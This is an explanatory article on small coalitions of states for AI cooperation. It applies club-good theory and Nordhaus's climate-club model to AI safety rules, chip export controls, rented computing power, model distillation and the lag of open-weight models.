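# Clubs and Small Coalitions of States for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence

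## What a club of states is and which ones exist for AI

In the study of international relations, a club is a voluntary group of states that share some benefit and can keep it from other states. Economists have worked with the idea for about sixty years, and most of the writing on clubs of states concerns climate policy and trade. *Climate club politics*, Unger's 2026 review of 136 publications, describes climate clubs as alliances that governments form hoping to move faster than multilateral talks allow. These clubs have fewer members, can stick to one topic, and can leave out states that will not accept the rules.

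Since 2021, governments have set up several small groups for artificial intelligence or the chips it runs on, and have given AI work to older groups. These groups range from two to 38 members. They also differ in purpose, which largely determines which states each group should include.

### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

Economists classify benefits by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the provider can exclude people. A public good, such as street lighting, is a benefit that many can enjoy at once and that nobody can keep from anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples among states. For AI, the clearest public good is a low risk of catastrophe. If careful testing stops a dangerous model from spreading, a country that did no testing is as safe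 as the country that paid for the tests.

A club good also serves many people at once, but its provider can exclude outsiders. One more subscriber to a television channel takes nothing from the others, and the company can cut off anybody who stops paying. An AI model that customers reach over the internet is similar. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) points out that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per user, while access to them remains easy to restrict. But each answer takes up time on a chip that other customers then can't use, so access to a model is a club good only while there is spare capacity.

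Excludability, meaning how easily and reliably a provider can keep a benefit from non-members, is a matter of degree. A company can restrict access to its model, but it cannot recall a published method for making models safer. Blomquist and colleagues expect that even methods protected as intellectual property will eventually influence practice across the field.

Free-riding is benefiting from a public good without contributing to it. In AI, a government can leave the testing of dangerous models to others and still be protected by it. Companies face the same temptation, because the company that does safety work bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the world may spend too little on AI safety as a result. They infer this from theory and from experience with climate and public health, and have not measured the shortfall. They also note an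 exception, which goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, that a state with enough at stake may pay for a public good by itself even if others benefit too. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, might well test their models for its own benefit.

Clubs are one proposed solution to free-riding, where each state would rather leave a duty to the others. Members share a benefit and withhold it from any state that doesn't perform the duty. In the climate model that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2015, non-members pay a tariff.

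### Naím's case for small numbers

Minilateralism is cooperation among the smallest number of states able to make a difference to a problem. In AI, for example, companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the machines needed to produce advanced chips, and those three governments can restrict sales of the machines without consulting the other 190 or so. The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím made it popular. Its opposite, multilateralism, need not involve every state. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the classic definition, under which three states are enough if they coordinate according to general principles, but adds that multilateral practice is typically inclusive.

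In *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in Foreign Policy, Naím proposed giving up on agreement among nearly 200 states and inviting, for each problem, "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact", which he called the magic number. He pointed to the failures of global negotiations. No worldwide trade deal had succeeded since 1994, when 123 countries negotiated the creation of the World Trade Organization, and there had been no significant agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1995. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had 184 ratifications, but the United States, then the second-largest polluter, had not ratified it. For trade, Naím proposed the G20, a group with 85 percent of the world's economy. For climate, the number was also about 20, since the top 20 polluters produced 75 percent of emissions. He put it at 21 for nuclear proliferation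 and about a dozen for African poverty.

These numbers do not come from a single rule. The climate figure counts the states that cause the problem, the poverty figure mixes donors with the neediest recipients, and the nuclear figure includes several powers only because they care about the issue. The essay is more useful for thinking about whom to invite than as a method for deciding.

Naím expected excluded countries to call the approach undemocratic, and answered that a small group should leave its deal open to any country willing to follow the rules. *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that the debate had almost entirely ignored norms and legality. Letting countries join later does not fully answer that objection, since they would be accepting rules they had no part in writing.

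Having fewer states makes bargaining simpler but does not give them a reason to agree, and much of the deadlock over AI is between the United States and China. Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it chose to, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give third parties access to confidential models. If Chatham House is right, even talks between these two states alone would be deadlocked. The main small groups for AI include one of the two powers but not the other.

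### Chips, data centres and frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. To train one and run it for customers, developers need compute, which means specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them, and the data centres that house them. Chatham House cites an industry estimate of $527 billion for the biggest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that training a single future model could require $100 billion in capital.

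Few companies make and supply the chips. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from one Dutch company, ASML. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes lithography as a bottleneck. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft then rent out the computing power. A chokepoint is a step that so few firms or states can perform that they can block others, and this supply chain has several. States that hold one can withhold part of the AI supply chain itself. No group of states can exclude another from the benefits of a stable atmosphere, so designers of climate clubs had to rely on trade penalties instead.

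### Safety clubs and denial clubs

They might withhold it for either of two reasons. A safety club exists to reduce AI risks that members and outsiders share, such as a system that escapes its developers' control or helps someone make a biological weapon. The harm would cross borders, so each state that adopts the club's rules makes the others a little safer. The members should be most eager to recruit the states with the most advanced models, including their rivals. A denial club exists to keep its members ahead by withholding AI inputs from rivals, so admitting a rival would defeat its purpose.

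A club's size is a poor guide to whether it is a safety club or a denial club. A denial club also wants recruits, provided they are suppliers who might otherwise sell to the rival, and growth has drawbacks for a safety club. Unger reports that members of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition found it harder to agree on common objectives as their numbers rose. Both kinds of club may also withhold chips or access to models. A safety club does this to get outsiders to accept its rules and should stop once they do, whereas for a denial club withholding is the whole purpose. To tell which kind a group is, one can ask what its members would do if their chief rival offered to accept every rule.

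Few real groups are easy to classify. The international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, works on the science of evaluating AI, which is as close to a pure safety aim as any group comes. Yet the AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's own institute, lists only ten members, and China is not among them. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) coded fifteen international AI bodies and agreements by how they admit members and what they emphasise. The network was the narrowest, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 for a club to 1 for universal membership. The scores are their own judgments, and nobody has tested whether other coders would agree, but the conclusion that the network is narrow hardly depends on the exact scores.

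Blomquist and colleagues give one reason a safety group might be only partly open to outsiders. Some safety measures also make AI more capable, and some require advanced capabilities to carry out. A government may therefore keep its safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even where sharing them would make everyone safer.

Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition that the United States launched in December 2025, has mixed aims partly because its members want different things. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, tied it to winning the AI race in remarks carried by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He wanted the best technology, the largest market share and secure supplies, and he warned that opponents were using dependency "as a leash". The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) speaks instead of resilient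 supply and new opportunities for European business. Protecting one's own supplies is strictly neither a safety aim nor a denial aim, since a state can do it without wanting to hold anyone back. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is broad enough to cover all of these motives, since it refers to mutual prosperity, economic security and trustworthy AI. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis of India's position notes that some outsiders already called the coalition a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

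In November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. According to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), the declaration is meant to combat both the unauthorised transfer of technology and its misuse. The same controls can protect a technological lead by stopping transfers and reduce a danger to everyone by stopping misuse. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, dismissed the group as an "exclusive small circle" acting in the name of security.

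A government can pursue both aims towards the same country at once. In September, *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. Xi Jinping made a three-day visit to the White House that month. Meanwhile, American export rules continued to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

### The main groups at the end of 2026

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, fits the definition of a club poorly. Before its founding agreement existed, Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, classified its design as open to any sovereign state, with no test of shared values and an agenda centred on development. Under that design, the only outsiders would be states that chose not to join. WAICO matters here because it is the main alternative for countries that the American-led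 groups leave out.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 29 founding members on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). They included ten African and twelve Asian states, along with Russia, Brazil and Serbia (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November the total was 38, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026).

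Counts for Pax Silica vary slightly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) gives seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Taiwan probably accounts for the difference, since the Elcano Royal Institute lists it as a guest. The two camps also overlap. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published in June, lists Kazakhstan as a Pax Silica member, and three weeks later Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

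The allied chip controls have no membership list because they are national export rules that a few governments have roughly aligned.

| Group | Start | Members | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union | Common principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
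| Network of AI safety institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | November 2024 | Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States | Shared methods for measuring and evaluating advanced AI |
| Allied chip controls | October 2022 in the United States; 2023 in Japan and the Netherlands | Chiefly the United States, Japan and the Netherlands | Keeping advanced chips, and the machines that make them, from China |
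| Pax Silica | December 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026, by the count of ITIF | Secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres |
| AUKUS Pillar II | September 2021, as part of the AUKUS pact | Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Joint work on advanced military technology, including AI |
| The Quad | 2007; revived in 2017 | Australia, India, Japan and the United States | Cooperation in the Indo-Pacific, including on critical and emerging technology |
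| Trade and Technology Council | June 2021 | The European Union and the United States | Coordinating policy on trade and technology |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement signed July 2026 | 38 founding members by November 2026, as Cao and Sun reported | International cooperation on AI and its governance, with help for developing countries |

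## How a club makes joining worthwhile

### From swimming pools to climate treaties

The economic theory of clubs dates from a 1965 article by the American economist James Buchanan, who wanted to account for goods that lie between the purely private and the purely public. He observed, for example, that rich households tended to own their swimming pools, while communities with middle or low incomes organised shared ones. Sharing a pool divides its cost among the members. But Essential Scholars (2023), an introduction to Buchanan's ideas, explains that a shared facility gets congested if too many people join, which is one reason most clubs limit their membership. A pool club should keep admitting families until the saving from adding one more no longer makes up for the extra crowding.

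Buchanan's clubs were voluntary by design. According to *Retrospectives*, an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, he devised them in response to Paul Samuelson, whose analysis of public goods relied on a measure of welfare for society as a whole. Buchanan wanted each person to pay exactly what they chose. The theory therefore suits states, since no world government can tax them and a treaty binds only those that consent to it.

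Half a century later, *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) applied the idea to climate treaties and listed four conditions for a successful club. Members need a benefit they can share, such as the protection of a military alliance. The benefits to each member must exceed its dues. Members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves, and no member should want to leave. World trade works roughly this way, because a country keeps its own tariffs low as its dues and gets access to other countries' markets in return.

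Countries outside a climate club still benefit from a stable climate, so Nordhaus added a second benefit that the club can withhold from them: access to members' markets without a penalty tariff. An AI safety club would also need a second benefit that it can limit to members.

### Why states do too little alone

Nordhaus starts with countries that each look after their own interests. A country's welfare is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the damage it suffers from the whole world's emissions. Let γ be the global social cost of carbon, meaning the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to all countries together. Country i produces a share θᵢ of world output, and Nordhaus assumes that it suffers the same share of the damage. Avoiding one tonne therefore saves the country θᵢ × γ. It will pay for cuts up to that point and no further, so the carbon price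 it sets for itself is

priceᵢ = θᵢ × γ

To get the world average, weight each country's price by its size:

average price = Σ θᵢ × (θᵢ × γ) = γ × Σ θᵢ²

The efficient price, which counts the damage to everybody, is γ. The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration. It equals 1 if one country produces everything and 0.1 if ten equal countries do. For actual national economies it is about 0.12, so countries acting alone would set an average price of about 12 percent of the efficient one, or $3 if a tonne does $25 of damage. Nordhaus notes that a fuller model with 12 regions gave 11 percent.

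The shortfall arises even though every government in this model knows the damage exactly and acts sensibly in its own interest.

### Why coalitions without penalties stay small

Two countries both gain if each agrees to take into account the damage it does to the other. Extending the agreement to every country is difficult because each member has to do more as the coalition grows. It is acting on behalf of more countries, so it saves more by leaving, and it would still benefit from most of what the others do.

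To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are ten identical countries and each unit of effort by any of them is worth 1 to every country. Making e units costs e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Nordhaus uses the same shapes of cost and damage. A country acting alone makes 1 unit of effort. In a coalition of m countries, each member makes m units, because it counts the benefit to all m members. The table compares what a member gets by staying with what it would get by leaving, if the remaining members then reduced their effort to suit the smaller group.

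| Members | Effort by each | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A group of two countries is stable, members of a group of three are indifferent between staying and leaving, and a group of four falls apart. A member of a group of m countries stays only if (m − 1)(m − 3) is zero or less, so a stable group has at most three members. Full cooperation would give every country 50, compared with 9.5 if they all acted alone, but a single deserter would get 81.5. Nordhaus reports the same limit of two or three, and neither the number of countries nor the size of the damage changes it. If the ten countries form five pairs, the average carbon price doubles but is still only a fifth of the efficient level.

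He also ran simulations that started from a real group, the countries that took on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Without penalties, every simulation ended with all countries acting alone again.

Other economists have found ways round the limit. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) assume that members cooperate only partly and find that coalitions can be large and grow over time. This is broadly consistent with Nordhaus's summary that coalitions tend to be small or shallow, because partial cooperation is shallow. In Dutta and Mateen's (2025) model, clubs have at most three members when states cannot pay each other. If members can pay non-members, the club grows to half of all countries, and if non-members can pay too, there is an outcome in which every country takes part.

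Nordhaus left payments out because he thought haggling over them would break coalitions up. In his example, three countries split a gain of 300 equally, but two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Some majority can overturn any other division in the same way. This assumes that a majority can redivide the gains at will, whereas Dutta and Mateen assume that states pay voluntarily. Whether payments would hold a club together may therefore depend a good deal on its voting rules.

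### What a tariff on outsiders changes

Within a climate agreement, members can punish a country that leaves only by cutting their own emissions less, which also hurts them. Nordhaus therefore proposed an external penalty, meaning one imposed in a field the agreement does not govern. Each member of his club sets a carbon price at or above an agreed target and charges the same percentage tariff on all imports from outside the club. He preferred this to a duty on the carbon content of imports because many emissions come from things that are not traded internationally. The United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

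In the model, members also benefit from imposing the tariff. A large buyer usually gains from a small tariff because foreign sellers absorb part of the cost, so members have no reason to exempt outsiders. Most sanctions, by contrast, also hurt the countries that impose them. Nordhaus gives the example of Europe penalising Russian energy companies, which would probably raise energy prices in Europe.

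He calculates whether the United States would gain by joining if all other high-income countries had joined and the target carbon price were $25 a tonne. With no tariff, joining would cost the United States $11.9 billion a year in emission cuts and spare it $10.7 billion in damage. Staying out would cost $0.3 billion and still spare it $7.3 billion, because it benefits from the other members' cuts. It would therefore be $8.2 billion better off staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, staying out would cost a further $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion from tariffs on the remaining non-members. The United States would then be $44.1 billion better off joining.

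About 70 percent of that swing comes from charging tariffs and 30 percent from avoiding them. The tariff income disappears once everyone has joined, and then only the cost of being the one outsider keeps members in. Nordhaus puts that cost at $10 billion a year for the United States with a 2 percent tariff. That is more than the $8.2 billion it would save by leaving, but the margin is much smaller than in his first example.

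Nordhaus then ran 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff for 15 countries and regions. Some of the results for participation were:

| Target carbon price per tonne | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with membership changing constantly |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with membership changing constantly |
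| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

A tariff of a few percent is enough to get countries to accept a modest rule but far too low for a demanding one. If every country took part, the $25 carbon price would cut emissions by 18 percent and the $100 price by 72 percent. But to join, a large country would have to raise the price it would set on its own from $2.50 to $25 in the first case and from $10 to $100 in the second, while the cost of being shut out stays the same. At mid-range tariffs, requiring $100 produced a lower average carbon price than requiring $50, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff.

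Regions that trade a lot and emit little per unit of output joined most often. Canada took part in 88 percent of the cases with a tariff, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and South Africa in 45 percent.

These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate and that governments first amend trade law to allow the tariffs. Nordhaus called the exercise an extended example, not a treaty proposal, and warned that it could endanger the trading system.

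### Later tests of the climate club

*Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus, 2021) extended the model from one period to many and added technical progress. It found that tariffs and rapid progress in clean technology could together bring about deep emission cuts, but neither could alone. Tariffs were not enough while the cuts remained very expensive, and countries would still free-ride if clean technology improved rapidly but there were no tariffs.

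The most thorough test so far is *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025, *Econometrica*). It models 18 industries in 19 countries and regions, using 2014 trade data, and compares two ways of using border taxes.

In one version, every government taxes the carbon in its imports and otherwise acts in its own interest. These border taxes lowered world emissions by 1.3 percent beyond what the governments' own carbon taxes achieved. The globally optimal carbon tax would have lowered them by a further 37.6 percent, so the border taxes achieved only 3.4 percent of the possible reduction. Industries that trade little produce over 80 percent of the emissions from production, and border taxes miss most of these. The taxes are also based on the average emissions of a whole industry, so no single firm has a reason to cut its own. And when taxed countries buy less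 fuel, its price falls and other countries burn more.

In the other version, a country can escape the border taxes by joining a club and adopting its carbon price, which makes the taxes far more effective. The outcome depends on who founds the club. With the European Union alone as founder, the highest price at which every country still joins is $36 a tonne, and emissions fall by 13.4 percent. Adding the United States raises the price to $53 and the cut to 18.6 percent. Adding China as well raises them to $89 and 28 percent. The best possible cut was 41 percent, so the three clubs achieve 33, 45 and 68 percent of that cut.

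Farrokhi and Lashkaripour let countries outside the club retaliate in their model, which answers one of the main doubts about Nordhaus's 2015 model. Their penalties are also heavier. Import and export measures together have a median of about 17 percent, whereas Nordhaus went no higher than 10 percent. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour chose a carbon price at which every country joins, so their finding is really the price rather than the full membership.

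If the European Union and the United States found the club, other countries join in an order that follows trade. Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey join in the first round, China in the fifth and India in the last. Each new member increases the penalty for countries still outside.

In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2024) finds that the best club for world welfare would have a carbon tax of $100, a tariff of 50 percent and every country except Russia as a member. These studies are all simulations, and their results differ on how large the penalty should be, but in all of them a demanding rule requires a severe penalty.

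### The G7's Climate Club

No government has tried this. The G7 founded a Climate Club in December 2022, but its *Terms of Reference for the Climate Club* (2022) describe an "open, cooperative and inclusive" forum focused first on heavy industry such as steel and cement. Countries that take part indicate their commitment to the Paris Agreement and to net zero emissions by around mid-century. Members compare policies, look for common definitions of low-emission materials, and can choose to help developing countries. The terms contain no minimum carbon price, no tariff on outsiders, and no procedure for dealing with a member that falls short.

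The Climate Club's membership has grown steadily. It launched with 36 countries on 1 December 2023, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which runs the interim secretariat with the OECD. The Climate Club Interim Secretariat's *Update for the Steel Committee* (2024) gave 38 members in May 2024, and an encyclopedia entry, *Climate club*, gives 46 for May 2025. Turkey took over as co-chair alongside Germany at the end of 2025, according to *Türkiye and Germany to Co-Chair the Climate Club* (2025), from Türkiye's Directorate of Climate Change.

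The forum hardly meets Nordhaus's conditions for a club, because its members cannot exclude or penalise anybody. A country can join without changing its policies or stay out without losing much, so the forum does not reduce free-riding, and its growing membership is little evidence of lower emissions. It could still help with the technical progress that Nordhaus's later model also requires, if common standards create a market for clean steel and bring down its cost.

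Smaller groups still have appeal. The UN climate talks in Antalya ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Clean Energy Wire's *Alliance of climate-ambitious countries needed as COP31 ends without deal* (2026) reports that German researchers, campaigners and Germany's environment agency responded by calling for coalitions of countries that want to give up fossil fuels.

### A safety rule among ten states

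The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose ten equal states are considering a rule that developers must test dangerous models before release. Each state that follows the rule gives up 3 units of value and provides 1 unit to every state, including itself. Unlike the carbon price, the rule is all or nothing.

A state that follows the rule gives up 3 and gets back 1 in safety, so it loses 2 whatever the others do, and no state joins alone. If all ten followed the rule, each would gain 10 in safety and give up 3, leaving it 7 better off than with no rule. But any one of them could get 9 by dropping out while the others stayed in.

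Now suppose that membership also brings a reward of 0.4 for each other member, perhaps through shared access to AI models. With five other members the reward is 2, which covers the loss from joining. A state breaks even if it joins as the sixth member and gains if it joins as the seventh or later. When all ten states are members, each gets 10.6, and a state that left would get 9.

There are now two stable outcomes, one with every state in the club and one with no club. A second member would collect only 0.4, so the club can't grow from nothing one state at a time. Some group of five has to commit first. Each founder would then have 3.6, better than the zero it gets with no club, although it would have 4 if it stayed out while the other four kept the club going. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's founding members have the same role, since they are bound to the rules in the model before anyone else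 decides.

A rival supplier changes the sums by giving outsiders something for staying out.

| Rival's offer to each outsider | Reward needed to make joining pay | Size of club at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | None, since nine other members bring only 3.6 |

The rival can break up even a club of all ten by offering 2, less than the club's full reward of 3.6, because its offer comes with no costly rule. If better testing tools cut the cost of following the club's rule from 3 to 2, joining would be worthwhile at four members with no rival, and a club of nine could survive the offer of 2.

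A state's decision to join is the same whether members reward each other or punish outsiders. A penalty of 0.4 that each member imposes on every outsider gives the same thresholds. But punishment leaves outsiders worse off. When six states have joined, an outsider gets a safety benefit of 6 if the club only rewards its members, and is left with 3.6 if it punishes outsiders. Offering states a new kind of access is a reward, while cutting off chips that they could buy before is a punishment, which they are likely to resent.

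The example also assumes that each new member increases the reward, as might happen if states pooled research. When members share scarce computing time, however, each new member leaves less for the others, as in Buchanan's pool. If the club divides a fixed stock worth 12 equally, six members get 2 each and just break even. A seventh would reduce everyone's share to about 1.7, so it has no reason to join. The other six would benefit if it did, because its safety work is worth 1 to each of them and their shares would fall by only about 0.3.

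### Which assumptions hold for AI

As with climate change, states can free-ride on each other's efforts wherever the harm from AI crosses borders, so a club needs a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders. Nordhaus's price formula needs a change to apply to AI. It assumes that each country's share of emissions equals its share of the damage, but a few states do most of the work on frontier models, while the harm from an accident could fall anywhere. If two states did all the dangerous development and each would bear a quarter of the harm, self-interest would lead each to take account of only 25 percent of the harm from its own work. This is about twice the figure for carbon, but it still leaves out most of the harm.

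Effort on AI safety is much harder to measure than a carbon price, which other governments can look up. Nordhaus's model assumes that a country which joins also complies. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* separates the incentive to make a serious commitment from the incentives to stay and to comply. With AI, the incentive to comply may be the hardest to supply, since a state can require tests and then let its companies run them badly. In the ten-state example, a member that secretly skipped the rule would keep its rewards and be 2 better off. Other members would need to inspect, and Chatham House has argued that China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential models. Counting chips would be easier, but it measures how much a state can build rather than how carefully it builds.

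There is no agreed figure for the damage from AI either. Even for carbon, the Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* objects that estimates depend on a subjective choice about how much weight to give the future, and that a common price would be very hard to negotiate. Nordhaus could at least test a range, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. Governments differ far more over the dangers of AI. In the example, a state that valued the rule at 3 would follow it without any club, while one that valued it at 0.1 would join only once the club had at least eight members.

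Damage from AI might also not rise steadily the way it does in the climate models. Nordhaus mentions that a catastrophic threshold, which he did not model, would raise different problems. Suppose that one careless state is enough to cause a disaster, so that the rule is worth 10 to each state if all ten follow it and nothing otherwise. Once all ten had joined, a state that left would save 3 and lose 10, so no state would need a reward to stay. But no state would want to follow the rule while it doubted that all the others would. The difficulty would then be trust, and tariffs or rewards would help mainly by persuading the last few doubters to join.

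Penalties are probably also more expensive to impose in AI. Nordhaus's tariff earns money for the country that imposes it, while a state that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. The loss is small when chips are scarce and another buyer is waiting, and larger when they are plentiful. A club could withhold other AI benefits from non-members, but few of these penalties are likely to raise money as a tariff does.

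Nordhaus also allows for only one club, partly for convenience, since dividing 15 regions into groups in every possible way would have meant checking about a trillion cases. The simplification is reasonable for a global climate treaty but doubtful for AI, because China and the United States already lead separate groups and, as the offer of 2 in the example shows, a second supplier can matter a great deal.

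The climate models also leave out rivalry. Each country in them cares only about its own income, but governments that see AI as a race also care about being ahead. Suppose that a state which follows the safety rule falls behind each state that ignores it, and that the state ahead gains 0.2 while the one behind loses 0.2. By joining, a state falls behind every outsider and gives up a lead over every member. Either way it loses 0.2 against each of the nine others, or 1.8 in all, which raises the net cost of joining from 2 to 3.8. Full membership brings a reward of only 3.6, so the club fails even with no rival supplier.

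## Which AI benefits can be withheld from outsiders

A club could try to withhold eight main AI benefits from outsiders: chipmaking machines, advanced chips, rented computing power, access to frontier models, the model files themselves, safety methods, warnings of incidents and software flaws, and access to members' markets. Goods that only a few factories can make are generally the easiest to withhold, and published knowledge is the hardest. Most of the others leak, so a club has to consider how much reaches outsiders and how soon.

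### Machines, chips and rented computing power

The Dutch, Japanese and American governments use export licences to decide who can buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. The makers sell few of these machines, and their own engineers install and service them, so a buyer can hardly hide one. Withholding them costs the makers sales to China. The effect on China seems to be large. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and attributes the gap partly to export controls. But access to the machines would attract few new members to a club, because few states have a factory that could use them.

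Far more states want advanced chips. The United States controls most of the supply, since Nvidia and its main competitors are American, but the chips reach customers through server makers and distributors, and some end up in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's computing power, though only 3 percent of the world's. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The smuggling alleged in court cases and press investigations alone comes to nearly 300,000, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, which Epoch AI cites, estimated 452,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6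 billion of exports to China.

A government can also reverse a decision to withhold a benefit. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all chip smuggling up to then.

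An outsider that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s between 2022 and the end of 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available for rent. Unlike chip sellers, cloud companies keep the hardware, so they can cut off a customer at any time. But it can be hard to know who the customer is, since a company can rent through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller. For years the United States did little to stop outsiders from renting chips. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US export rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips outside China. The rules became stricter in November.

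Rented computing power could attract even rich states to a club. AMC Insights (2026), published on Uppsala University's website, puts Europe's working AI compute at about a tenth of America's and projects a substantial gap until at least 2030. But each member's share of the rented computing power would shrink as the club grew.

### Frontier models and copies of them

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Its developer can keep the file and let customers use the model over the internet, or publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A developer that keeps the file can close any customer's account, but it can't take back weights it has published. A club would therefore probably give its members access to a model rather than the file, since a single leaked copy would permanently end the club's control of the model.

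Outsiders still get access to models, sometimes legally. In July 2026, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The US Defense Department lists all three as linked to the Chinese military, but the export rules didn't cover Singapore.

Outsiders can also copy much of a model's ability without having the file. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models but forbid competitors to do so. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by the American company Anthropic, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. In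 June Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million more in about six weeks. By September it was accusing seven Chinese companies, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a story in The Hacker News, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls, so it has an interest in the matter. But American security agencies made the same accusation in September 2026. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy and a way to develop models much faster and more cheaply. However, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying, and these companies also do their own research.

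The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a better guide to how long a club could keep its advantage. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

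The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in cyber skills was six to seven months in October.

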